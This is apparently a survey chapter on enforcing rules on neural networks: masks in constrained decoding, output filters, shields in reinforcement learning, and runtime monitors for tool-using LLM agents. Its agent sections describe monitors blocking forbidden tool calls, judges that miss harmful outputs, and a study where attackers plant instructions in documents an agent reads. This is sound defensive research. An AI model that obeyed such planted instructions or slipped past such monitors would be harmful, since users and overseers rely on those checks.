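Masked output doesn't show how much probability the model gave to the permitted tokens before masking. If they had only 1% in total, the mask multiplies each of their probabilities by 100, and the output looks completely compliant. A model that gave them 99% could produce the same output. *Constraint-Aware Training* illustrates this with three tokens, the last of which is forbidden. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 become 0.8 and 0.2 after masking, and so do 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, although the permitted tokens had a total probability of 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

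The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. Here the masked probability of every permitted token is its original probability divided by the allowed mass. As Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show, the divergence at each step is therefore simply

log(1 / allowed mass).

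Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 4.6 nats when the allowed tokens have 1% of the probability mass, 0.69 nats when they have 50%, and zero when they have 100%.

The divergences at each step add up over a whole text. In the three-bit example, the string 100 requires two steps with an allowed mass of 1/2, for a total of 1.39 nats, and the other two strings require one such step each, or 0.69 nats. Masking produces 100 half the time, so the average is 1.04 nats. Exact conditioning would reduce the average only to log(8/3), or 0.98 nats, because the model produces a valid string with probability 3/8. The 0.98 nats is also the model's semantic loss for this rule. The corrections described above can remove the extra 0.06 nats, but the rest comes from the mismatch between the model and the rule, which remains unless the weights or the prompt change.

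Without the mask, a model with a high allowed mass at every step can still break the rule often in long texts. If the allowed mass is 99% at every step, each step contributes only 0.01 nats, but the chance of writing 100 tokens without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of texts that long would break the rule.

Allowed mass also depends heavily on context. When a prompt asks a question and the grammar requires JSON, the model may give most of its probability to a conversational opening such as "Ok" and very little to a curly bracket. In one example from Reddy and colleagues, the allowed mass was close to zero for the first few tokens and never exceeded 0.53.

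Their remedy is to let the model write a free draft first, then generate the JSON under a mask with the draft in its context. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of answers that were both correct and valid rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a one-billion-parameter model. The draft raises the allowed mass without changing any weights, so a high allowed mass after a helpful draft is weak evidence that the model is disposed to write JSON. A high value late in a masked text is also weak evidence, since the mask may have forced the opening that makes the rest likely.

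### Does constrained decoding make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that language models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did badly at joining the last letters of several words in JSON mode, which forces valid JSON. The researchers found that every response put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model had to answer before working anything out. Format restrictions sometimes helped with classification, probably because they ruled out answers outside the allowed categories.

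However, some of the largest losses in that study occurred without any mask. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.99% on GSM8K when the prompt simply asked for JSON, but 23.44% when the prompt also specified which fields to use.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two causes by running the same prompts with and without a mask. In six models with publicly available weights, they found a significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and 36 of these showed it even without the mask. The format instructions lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. The mask can do much more damage in particular cases. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy from the instructions alone, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59.4 points on mathematics when a grammar enforced XML, another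 data format.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, also traced most of the loss to differences in prompts and output formats, using eleven open models. They proved that a mask cannot reduce the probability of the correct answer if the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same and the mask permits that answer. Masking divides the probability of each permitted token by the total probability of all permitted tokens. That total is never greater than 1, so the probability of a valid answer cannot fall.

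The proof is compatible with the distortion in the PyTorch example because its baseline is decoding without a mask, whereas the baseline in the criticism of masking is exact conditioning. In the example, the correct function became slightly more probable, rising from 19.21% to 20.12%, while a wrong one rose to 57.70%.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish format constraints, which enforce the layout, from validity constraints, which also rule out impossible answers. In their last-letter task, every question had four names, so the validity constraint required exactly four letters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model reasons inside a JSON field and when it reasons freely before writing JSON.

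| Model | Inside JSON: no mask | Inside JSON: format | Inside JSON: format and validity | Free reasoning: no mask | Free reasoning: format | Free reasoning: format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 35.8 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

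For Llama 3 8B, whether the model reasons freely or inside JSON matters far more than the mask. Llama 3 8B gained 17.4 percentage points, from 53.6% to 71.0%, which was the largest gain from a validity constraint. The format constraint contributed nothing to it. In one case, a model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", and the rule requiring four letters changed this to "oyaa". Such gains require someone to know in advance what a correct answer looks like.

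The large improvements from the format constraint inside JSON are less impressive than they look, because Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model wrapped its JSON in a code block, even though many applications would accept it. Scoring choices like this can easily matter more than the effect under study. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one fixed set of GSM8K answers with three rules for extracting the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. Verma nevertheless reaches the opposite conclusion about the format tax, attributing it to the decoder rather than to the request for a format.

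Requiring structured output may lower a model's performance on hard problems even when it has no visible effect on easier ones. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, when it had to use a structured format. But the same paper cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The loss seems to depend on how close a task is to the limit of what the model can do, so I would not expect a single figure for it.

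The proof also does not cover a mask that restricts the reasoning itself. When Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy usually improved, but it fell for one model on AIME problems.

Masks are most clearly harmful when they forbid correct answers. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a mask meant to prevent type errors in TypeScript programs. The mask relied on a checker that did not support some legitimate features, such as referring to a function defined later in the file. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen-2.5-32B's programs passed all their tests 82.3% of the time without the mask and 72.3% with it. The mask pushed models into improbable code, and generation often continued until it reached the time or length limit.

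Biagiola and colleagues varied how much of a language's valid syntax the checker accepted. With a complete checker, constrained decoding improved correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model. Incomplete checkers reduced correctness by as much as 97% relative to the complete one. Fine-tuning the models on code that the TypeScript checker accepted reduced timeouts by 53–73%, presumably because the fine-tuned models gave more probability to tokens the mask allowed.

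A mask can also block an action that nobody meant to forbid. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an agent system in which models had to produce JSON with specified fields and could also call external tools. The mask blocked the tokens for calling a tool, so the models stopped using tools. Their output still had the required fields, so checking only the format would not have revealed the fault.

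## Output filters and shields: checking what the network has chosen

A mask has to work on unfinished text, so it suits only rules that software can apply to fragments. An output filter checks the whole output, so it can also apply the many rules that make sense only for a finished product, such as a requirement that a program pass its tests.

### Drawing again until an output passes

The simplest way to handle a bad output is rejection sampling. The system draws an output from the network, checks it, and redraws until one passes.

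Rejection sampling produces exactly the distribution that masking tends to distort. In the three-bit example, redrawing gives 100, 010 and 001 equal probabilities, whereas a mask favours 100. More generally, suppose the network produces a permitted output x with probability P(x), and any one draw passes the check with probability p. The chance that x is the first output to pass is

P(x) + (1 − p)P(x) + (1 − p)²P(x) + … = P(x)/p.

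Each term is the probability of drawing a certain number of outputs that break the rule and then drawing x. The terms sum to the network's probability for x, given that the output obeys the rule.

The drawback is time, because the average number of draws is 1/p. That is fewer than three for the three-bit strings, but 100 if only 1% of outputs comply. In that case, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 draws all fail, and a developer who wants a 99% chance of success must allow for 459. Practical systems therefore stop at some limit and return an error or a default answer.

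Rejections do not change the weights, so the next request will need just as many draws. However, the share of first drafts that pass measures how often the network satisfies the rule without the filter's help on the inputs that users actually send. A developer who logs this share gets the result of a removal test without running a separate one.

### Building a shield

A text filter can reject an output and sample another because nobody has to see the rejected drafts. A robot cannot undo a movement, so each action must be checked before the robot takes it. The check often has to cover several future steps, since a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge.

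In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their method needs a safety specification and a model of how the environment can behave, though the model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, and it has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

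Software turns the specification and the model into a game. In each round the environment picks any water level the model permits, and the controller opens or closes the valve. The software marks every position that breaks the specification, then repeatedly marks positions from which the controller cannot avoid a marked one, until none are left to mark. An action is safe if it can lead only to unmarked positions. Opening the valve at 94 litres commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres and fill the tank, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. This game has 602 positions, and computing the shield took less than a second.

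A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe, so it can protect a trained agent that was not designed to work with a shield.

The two arrangements can produce different behaviour. Suppose a driving agent would accelerate with probability 0.6, coast with probability 0.3 and brake with probability 0.1, and accelerating is unsafe. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, define the shielded choice by masking the unsafe actions, which gives 0.75 for coasting and 0.25 for braking. Redrawing until the action is safe would give the same result. A post-posed shield that always substitutes braking would give 0.3 for coasting and 0.7 for braking. To stay closer to the agent's preferences, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent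 rank its actions and the shield take the first safe one.

### What a shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the agent never breaks the specification as long as the environment behaves as the model permits, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation. These proofs don't depend on what the agent has learned. In a driving simulation, an agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed.

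The shield's guarantee depends on an accurate model of the tank and accurate readings of the water level. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The proof would still be correct for the modelled tank, but it would not apply to the real one.

In many environments no action is completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes shields for these cases. Software calculates the risk of each action, meaning the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. The shield permits actions whose risk is below a threshold, such as 5%. If every action exceeds the threshold, it permits the least risky one.

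This guarantee is much weaker than the one for the water tank. The threshold applies to each decision separately, and the calculation assumes that the agent will be careful afterwards. An agent that takes ten independent 5% risks of an accident has about a 40% chance of at least one.

Writing the model takes considerable expertise, which Pranger and Könighofer consider one of the main reasons few reinforcement-learning researchers use shields. Shperberg and colleagues do without a model by recording every catastrophic action in a table and forbidding the agent to repeat it in the same situation. A fleet of agents can share the table, but it can't block a catastrophic action the first time. A classifier trained on the recorded mistakes might recognise new ones, but it can also block safe actions and allow mistakes already in the table.

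### Runtime checks on language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools, which are functions that send an email, cancel a booking or run code. Developers rarely have a complete model of the environment in which an agent acts, so most checks are simpler than a shield. They compare a proposed call with a list of rules before the tool runs.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for these rules. Each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In one example, when the agent is about to transfer money, the rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, makes the agent ask the user first. Other responses stop the agent, run a prepared action or make the model reconsider.

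Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated household robot with instructions from ten categories of hazard. The rules cut the share of dangerous instructions it carried out from as much as 79% in a category to zero. Its success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. The rules also prevented every violation in eight traffic scenarios and more than 90% of unsafe code executions. Checking a rule's conditions took a few milliseconds. These are good results, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. In the code experiment, they also acted as the user who inspects each suspicious program, so part of that result reflects human judgement.

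A check can make an agent more successful as well as safer. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used a simulated airline whose booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids. Four short checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, because a forbidden cancellation would have left the wrong record in the database. In one task, the customer lies to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without them, because the code uses the booking record rather than the customer's story. The checks varied in quality. One was right all 161 times it blocked a call, while another was right only 2 times out of 42.

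An agent whose action is blocked still has to find an acceptable alternative. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but the agents often ran out of turns before finding one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that in most settings of *The Verifier Tax* the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

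*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a plan before it acts. A program verifier checks the plan against the rules, and a monitor checks every call as the agent makes it. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find another way to proceed. The table shows results for 50 airline tasks. The unguarded models had the airline's policy in their instructions but nothing to enforce it.

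| Model | No rule broken: unguarded | No rule broken: AgentSpec | No rule broken: Soteria | Task done, no rule broken: unguarded | Task done, no rule broken: AgentSpec | Task done, no rule broken: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64% | 84% | 100% | 34% | 50% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 76% | 100% | 28% | 36% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 62% | 100% | 30% | 26% | 70% |
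| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 86% | 100% | 52% | 56% | 88% |

Across three benchmarks with 207 tasks, Soteria had no violations with any of the four models. The guarantee comes from the monitor. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4 mini broke a rule in 20% of the airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 42%. The absence of violations is less surprising than it looks, because He and colleagues counted violations of the same formal rules that the monitor enforces, and they corrected and added some of those rules while auditing the results. The agents also completed many more tasks, which is more informative.

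Planning can also help with future duties. One benchmark requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A simple check can block the write, but it cannot make the agent read the file later. Soteria's verifier can reject a plan that leaves out the reading. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a gate can enforce a rule only if any violation becomes certain at some definite step and the gate can track the relevant history.

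### What code can decide

Ray imagines an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules. It must not exceed a daily spending limit for any recipient, it must send nothing after the user revokes its access, and it must not email personal information to anyone not on an approved list. A running total is enough to enforce the spending limit, and a single stored value is enough to enforce the revocation. But no simple calculation can determine whether an email contains personal information, because that depends on what the text means.

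Code can check a tool call's syntax, permissions and numerical limits, but some of these checks require more than the current call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that a harmful sequence may consist of individually ordinary calls, so the code needs a reliable record of earlier calls and of where their data came from.

Developers can sometimes replace a judgment about meaning with a check that code can perform. Code cannot determine whether a user would approve of a payment, but it can check whether the user named the recipient or has paid them before. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a rule of this kind on a simulated bank where attackers plant instructions in the documents an agent reads. The rule reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to zero. Because it was only a substitute for what the user wanted, it also blocked a legitimate payment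 to a company whose account number appeared only on its bill, even though the code applied it without error. The success rate on tasks without an attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%.

Where code can decide the property, filters have advantages over training. People can read and debate the rules, which they can't do with a few billion weights, and can change them without retraining the network. He and colleagues needed only a few hours to turn the airline's policy into 24 formulas. Most importantly, the guarantee holds regardless of what the network has learned. Without a monitor, the four models in the table broke a rule in 18% to 42% of tasks, and the same monitor reduced all four rates to zero. However, *ToolGuardian* (2026) cautions that a check that always gives the same answer may still be enforcing an incomplete policy.

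### When the check is another network

For properties such as deception or harm, a filter usually needs a learned judge, a second network trained to recognise them. The filter inherits the judge's errors, so it will miss some harmful outputs and block some harmless ones. Making the judge stricter reduces the misses but causes more false alarms.

In one of Ray's experiments, a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced successful attacks on an agent from 4.7% of episodes to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A 7-billion-parameter judge with a more lenient standard blocked only 12%, but attacks still succeeded in 3.2% of episodes, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Judges are also slow. Yu and colleagues found that runs took 74% longer when a language model checked every call that would change a record, while their own code made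 each decision in microseconds.

The errors also make the filter depend on the network behind it. Suppose a share h of the network's outputs is harmful, and the judge misses a share m of those and wrongly blocks a share f of the rest. Among the outputs that pass, the harmful share is

hm / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − f)).

Suppose a learned judge misses 5% of harmful outputs (m) and rejects 5% of harmless ones (f). If 0.1% of the network's outputs are harmful (h), about 0.005% of what passes is harmful. If h is 90%, the figure is 32%, even though the judge is just as accurate. Redrawing rejected outputs doesn't help, because it continues until the judge approves one, rightly or by mistake. A code check that never misses a violation has an m of zero, so nothing forbidden passes however large h is. With a learned judge, the system's safety still depends partly on the network's own tendency to produce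 harmful outputs.

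## Training with a mask or shield in place, then taking it away

Developers often keep a mask, filter or shield on during training as well as afterwards, and then the rule it enforces can affect what the network learns. Even after millions of training steps under the rule, the network often learns only part of it, or none, because the enforcing code removes the mistakes that training would otherwise correct.

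### Two parts of the ordinary loss

A language model's ordinary training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. In *Constraint-Aware Training*, Jinwoo Kim splits this loss in two. Let p(y) be the probability of the correct token and P the allowed mass. As long as the training text obeys the rule, the correct token is always an allowed one, and p(y) equals P multiplied by p(y)/P. Taking negative logarithms gives

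−log p(y) = −log P − log [p(y)/P].

The first term, −log P, is the semantic loss for the next token. The second term is the loss after masking, and it depends only on how the model divides its probability among the allowed tokens.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.3 to the correct token, 0.3 to a token that is allowed but wrong, and 0.4 to a forbidden token. The ordinary loss is −log 0.3, or 1.204. Of this, −log 0.6, or 0.511, comes from the total probability of the allowed tokens, and −log 0.5, or 0.693, comes from the correct token having half of that total.

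If developers train with the mask on and compute the loss from the masked probabilities, only the 0.693 part of the loss remains. The table shows how each part of the loss changes with each token's raw score. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to the number's sign, so a negative number means the score goes up.

| Part of the loss | Correct token | Allowed but wrong token | Forbidden token |
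|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed mass | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Choice among allowed tokens | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary loss (the sum) | −0.7 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

All the pressure on the forbidden token comes from the first row, which masked training drops. If the model cut the forbidden token's probability from 0.4 to 0.1 and divided the freed 0.3 equally between the other two tokens, the ordinary loss would fall to 0.799. The masked loss would stay at 0.693, so masked training would not reward the improvement.

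When the rule allows only one option, such as a required closing bracket, the masked loss is zero whatever the model predicts, so the model learns nothing from that token. Masked training therefore teaches the model less under a strict rule than under a loose one.

Kim points out that developers could also multiply the first term by a weight of their choice. A weight of 0 gives masked training, and 1 gives ordinary training. Anything above 1 amounts to ordinary training with an added semantic loss, so masks and penalties lie on a single scale. Kim's experiments compare only 0 and 1, and it is an open question whether other weights are useful.

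### What a model gains by leaving the rule out

Kim recommends masked training for models that will always run with the mask. If code will remove the forbidden tokens anyway, a model that learns to avoid them uses capacity to duplicate what the code does.

One of Kim's examples is a programming language with five variable names, x1 to x5. At any point exactly two of them are in scope, meaning the program has defined them and may use them. Suppose the last layer of the model passes on just one number, h, and the scores for the five names are 0, h, 2h, 3h and 4h. If a mask removes the three names that are out of scope, some value of h gives any desired ratio between the probabilities of the other two. Without a mask, no value of h can make x2 and x4 both more likely than x3, because the score for x3 always lies between theirs.

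Kim proves a general version of this. If the rule can allow any set of m tokens from a pool of at least 2m + 1, a model trained with the mask must pass at least m − 1 numbers to its output layer. A model that must also suppress the forbidden tokens needs at least 2m. In the example with five names, m is 2, so the minimums are 1 and 4.

To test the theorem, Kim trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on an artificial language with 61 variable names. Each statement listed the 12 names in scope and then used one of them, with a function name indicating which were likely. The theorem gives a minimum width of 11 with the mask and 24 without it.

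With masked training, the avoidable part of the loss fell from 0.01 at width 10 to 0.0004 at width 11, and further width helped little. With ordinary training, it stayed above 0.8 until the width reached 24 and was still 0.05 at width 64. The ordinary model has a harder task, so this comparison is a little unfair. But even when Kim applied the mask to both models at width 64, the ordinary model's avoidable loss was about 50 times as large (0.027 against 0.0005).

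The hardest part seems to be working out which names are currently forbidden. When the same 12 names were in scope throughout the training text, both methods reached almost the same low loss at width 12. Masked training also needed less data. When both models were tested with the mask on, one trained with it on 2.4 million examples did better than one trained without it on 36 million.

Kim used a second artificial language to test models with the mask removed. Each statement contained an arithmetic formula, and the remainder after dividing its value by 5 decided which of five groups of names was allowed. A tag in the statement set the preferences within the group. The models trained with the mask had learned what the tag meant but nothing about the formulas. When no code supplied the answer, they favoured the right group about one time in five, which is chance.

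The models trained without the mask learned some of the rule's arithmetic, and deeper models learned more of it. Models with eight layers identified the right group at least 95% of the time for formulas with up to seven or eight operators, depending on the run. Models with two layers reached that accuracy only for formulas with up to three or four operators. None of the models was reliable on longer formulas.

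These experiments use artificial languages and tiny models. A developer who used masked training on a large language model would probably start from one that had already learned much of the rule from ordinary text.

### Building the rule into the last layer

The same thing can happen when a rule is part of the network's own output layer. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, designed a layer that can replace the usual last layer of a classifier and guarantees that its output satisfies a logical formula. The probability it gives to a combination of labels y for an input x is

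p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x).

Here q is a distribution the network learns, and it can include correlations between labels. The factor c is 1 if the combination of labels satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the total probability q gives to permitted combinations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Both q and c are circuits like those used for semantic loss, built so that software can multiply them and compute Z in time proportional to the size of the product.

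One of Ahmed and colleagues' example rules is that anything labelled "cat" must also be labelled "animal". Suppose q treats the two labels as independent and gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "animal" only 0.2. It then gives a probability of 0.72 to "cat but not animal", which breaks the rule. The layer discards that answer and rescales the remaining 0.28, so "cat and animal" rises from 0.18 to 0.64. The user sees a valid prediction even though the network's own most likely answer broke the rule.

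Training on correct labels does not necessarily repair this. For a permitted label, the loss is

−log p(y | x) = −log q(y | x) + log Z(x).

The semantic loss of q is −log Z, so the layer's loss equals the ordinary loss minus the semantic loss. In the example, that is 1.715 − 1.273 = 0.442. This is Kim's split applied to a whole output instead of one token. The layer cancels the part of the loss that would have trained q to avoid predicting "cat" without "animal".

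Ahmed and colleagues also describe a more efficient version with a single circuit. The circuit's structure encodes the rule, and the rest of the network only sets the numbers inside it. This version has no separate q, so a developer can't remove the rule and test what remains.

*To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond* (2026) compiles an ontology, a formal description of how concepts relate, into one circuit and uses it for both a semantic loss and a semantic probabilistic layer. The paper suggests using the loss, with a small multiplier, when the ontology may contain errors. The probabilistic layer would enforce those errors on every output.

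Some layers also handle rules about quantities. In *MultiplexNet*, Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues take a rule such as "x must be at least 2 or at most −2" and give the network one transformation for each option. The first makes the raw output non-negative and adds 2, and the second makes it non-positive and subtracts 2. The network also learns which transformation to use. The final output always satisfies the rule, and training never requires the raw output to satisfy it.

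### Game-playing agents without their mask

In reinforcement learning, developers often use a mask to stop an agent from choosing illegal moves in a game. Like a language model, the agent scores every option, and training raises the scores of those that led to more reward.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show how a mask changes this process, using an example with four equally likely actions, the third of which is invalid. If the agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1, training without a mask pushes the four scores by 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With a mask, the pushes are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the invalid action's score doesn't move. Huang and Ontañón proved that this is a correct training signal for the agent together with its mask, but it doesn't indicate how the agent should behave without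 the mask.

The invalid action can still become less likely as a side effect. If all the scores started at 1 and moved by those amounts, the invalid action's probability without the mask would fall from 25% to about 23%, because the first action's score is now higher. So an agent that learns a strong preference for good actions will also avoid some invalid ones, even though it was never trained to avoid them.

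Huang and Ontañón measured the result in a simple strategy game. The agent had to pick one of its units by choosing a square on the map, then order it to gather resources. A good score was about 40. Usually only two units were available, so a random square was valid one time in eight on the smallest map and about one time in 300 on the largest. The mask covered which unit to use and which to attack, but not the other details of an order.

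Some agents trained with the mask and were then tested without it. Others never had a mask and lost points for each invalid action. The table shows averages over four runs. The penalty was 0.01 per invalid action, the best of the settings tested.

| Map | Mask kept: score | Mask removed: score | Mask removed: invalid unit choices per episode | Penalty: score | Penalty: invalid unit choices per episode |
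|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.00 | 33.53 | 63.57 | 40.00 | 0.02 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.00 | 25.93 | 128.76 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.00 | 17.32 | 165.12 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.00 | 17.37 | 150.06 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

An episode lasted at most 200 steps, so on the largest map about three-quarters of the agent's choices were invalid once the mask was removed. That is a poor result for an agent that had never made an invalid choice during training, but it is far better than chance, which would make almost every choice invalid. Most of the difference is probably a side effect of learning good actions, since the useful units tend to be in the same few places.

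The penalised agents, by contrast, almost never chose an invalid unit on the larger maps, but they also gathered almost nothing. They look best if we count only violations, so a removal test also needs to measure success at the task.

### How training without a mask can teach too much

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found one reason why agents without a mask find the task so hard. Such agents can learn to avoid an action so thoroughly that they avoid it even where it is valid.

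In their example, an agent must walk along a corridor to a staircase and then go down. "Descend" is invalid everywhere in the corridor, so attempting it there does worse than walking on, and training lowers that action's score. Because the network uses many of the same weights for every position, the score also falls at the staircase before the agent has ever been there.

Zabounidis and colleagues proved a bound on this effect for networks whose scores are a weighted sum of shared features. If there are n equally likely actions at the start and training has pushed the score down by a total of K at a place the agent has not yet visited, the action's probability there is at most

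e^(−K) / n.

With 43 actions and K = 5, the bound on the probability is about 0.016%. The bound holds only if the new state's features overlap with those of states already visited. Developers often add a bonus that rewards an agent for spreading its choices across more actions, which keeps the probability from falling to zero but doesn't remove the effect.

The researchers observed the same pattern in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which only five to eight are usually valid. In agents trained without a mask, the probability of descending while standing on a staircase started at about 2.3%, fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and took more than 100 million frames to get back above 1%. In agents trained with a mask, the same probability was between 50% and 100%.

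Huang and Ontañón's penalised agents may have failed partly for this reason, although they also had trouble finding any reward to learn from. The Craftax agents trained for a billion steps and eventually recovered. The best type of network scored 43.9 without a mask, compared with 45.6 with one.

The masked agents, however, depended completely on the mask. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the true masks, the score fell from 45.6 to −0.9, roughly what an agent gets for dying without achieving anything. The other two types of network also fell to −0.9. In a much easier game about opening doors along a corridor, scores fell from between 0.9 and 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3.

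I would treat the −0.9 with some caution. The researchers describe it as the score with network-predicted masks, but these agents had never trained a predictor. If the agents ran with an untrained one, it may have blocked good actions, which is worse than no mask. Invalid actions in Craftax only waste a turn, so a complete collapse is surprising.

Zabounidis and colleagues found separate evidence that the masked agents had not learned when actions were valid. They compared the network's internal activity when an action was valid with its activity when the action was invalid. In masked agents, the two had a correlation of about 0.8 to 1.0 throughout training, so the network barely distinguished valid from invalid cases.

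Their remedy keeps the mask during training and also trains the network to predict which actions are valid. This reduced the correlation to about 0.4. When the agent used its own predictions as the mask at test time, it scored 43.2, compared with 48.8 with the true mask. A mask still blocks invalid actions, but the knowledge needed to produce it is now in the weights and is copied with them. The method requires correct labels for which actions are valid during training, and the researchers tested it only in games that supply them.

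### Switching off a shield

Removing a shield is riskier than removing a mask, because shields block actions that are possible but dangerous. Two studies from 2022 tested what agents do after losing a shield, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, used a two-player version of *Snake*, where a snake loses if it crashes. The shield blocked actions with too high a risk of a collision over the next several moves. Some agents trained without the shield, some trained with it, and a third group trained with an "informed shield", which also penalized the agent 100 points for every action it blocked. A strict version blocked actions with more than a 1% risk, and a lenient version blocked those with more than a 50% risk.

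After training, each agent played 1,000 games with no shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient informed shield | 741 | 925 |

The four agents performed almost identically with the shield on. When it was removed, the agent that had trained without a shield won most often and was best at avoiding collisions. It had crashed many times in training and lost 100 points each time. The ordinary shielded agent had never crashed, so it had no experience from which to learn that a dangerous turn was worse than a safe one.

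Penalizing blocked actions helped but did not close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the penalty comes too early. The agent is penalized for a move that might lead to a crash several steps later, but it never sees the crash, so the connection is harder to learn. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield should keep using it.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) found a more hopeful result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their agents moved around six small grid worlds that they could only partly observe. Some agents had a shield for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, and then the researchers switched it off abruptly. For others, they withdrew it gradually by lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of safety violations, averaged over the six worlds.

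| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

Here the agents that began with a shield ended up safer than those that never had one. Gradually withdrawing the shield eliminated nearly all violations, but only the agents that kept it were guaranteed to avoid violations entirely.

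The difference is probably mainly due to how much an agent could learn without a shield. In *Snake*, an unshielded agent collects apples, wins and crashes often enough to learn from all three. In Carr and colleagues' worlds, the reward comes only at the end and is hard to reach. An agent moving at random reached the exit in about 1% of attempts in one world and hit a trap about 95% of the time in another. The shield kept agents alive long enough to find a route to the goal, and an agent that has learned a safe route can stay safe by following it after the shield is removed.

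The shield's benefit also depended on the agents' limited view. When Carr and colleagues let the agents see everything, even those without a shield quickly learned the best behaviour in all six worlds. The advantage of starting with a shield might therefore be much smaller in a game like *Snake*, where the whole board is visible.

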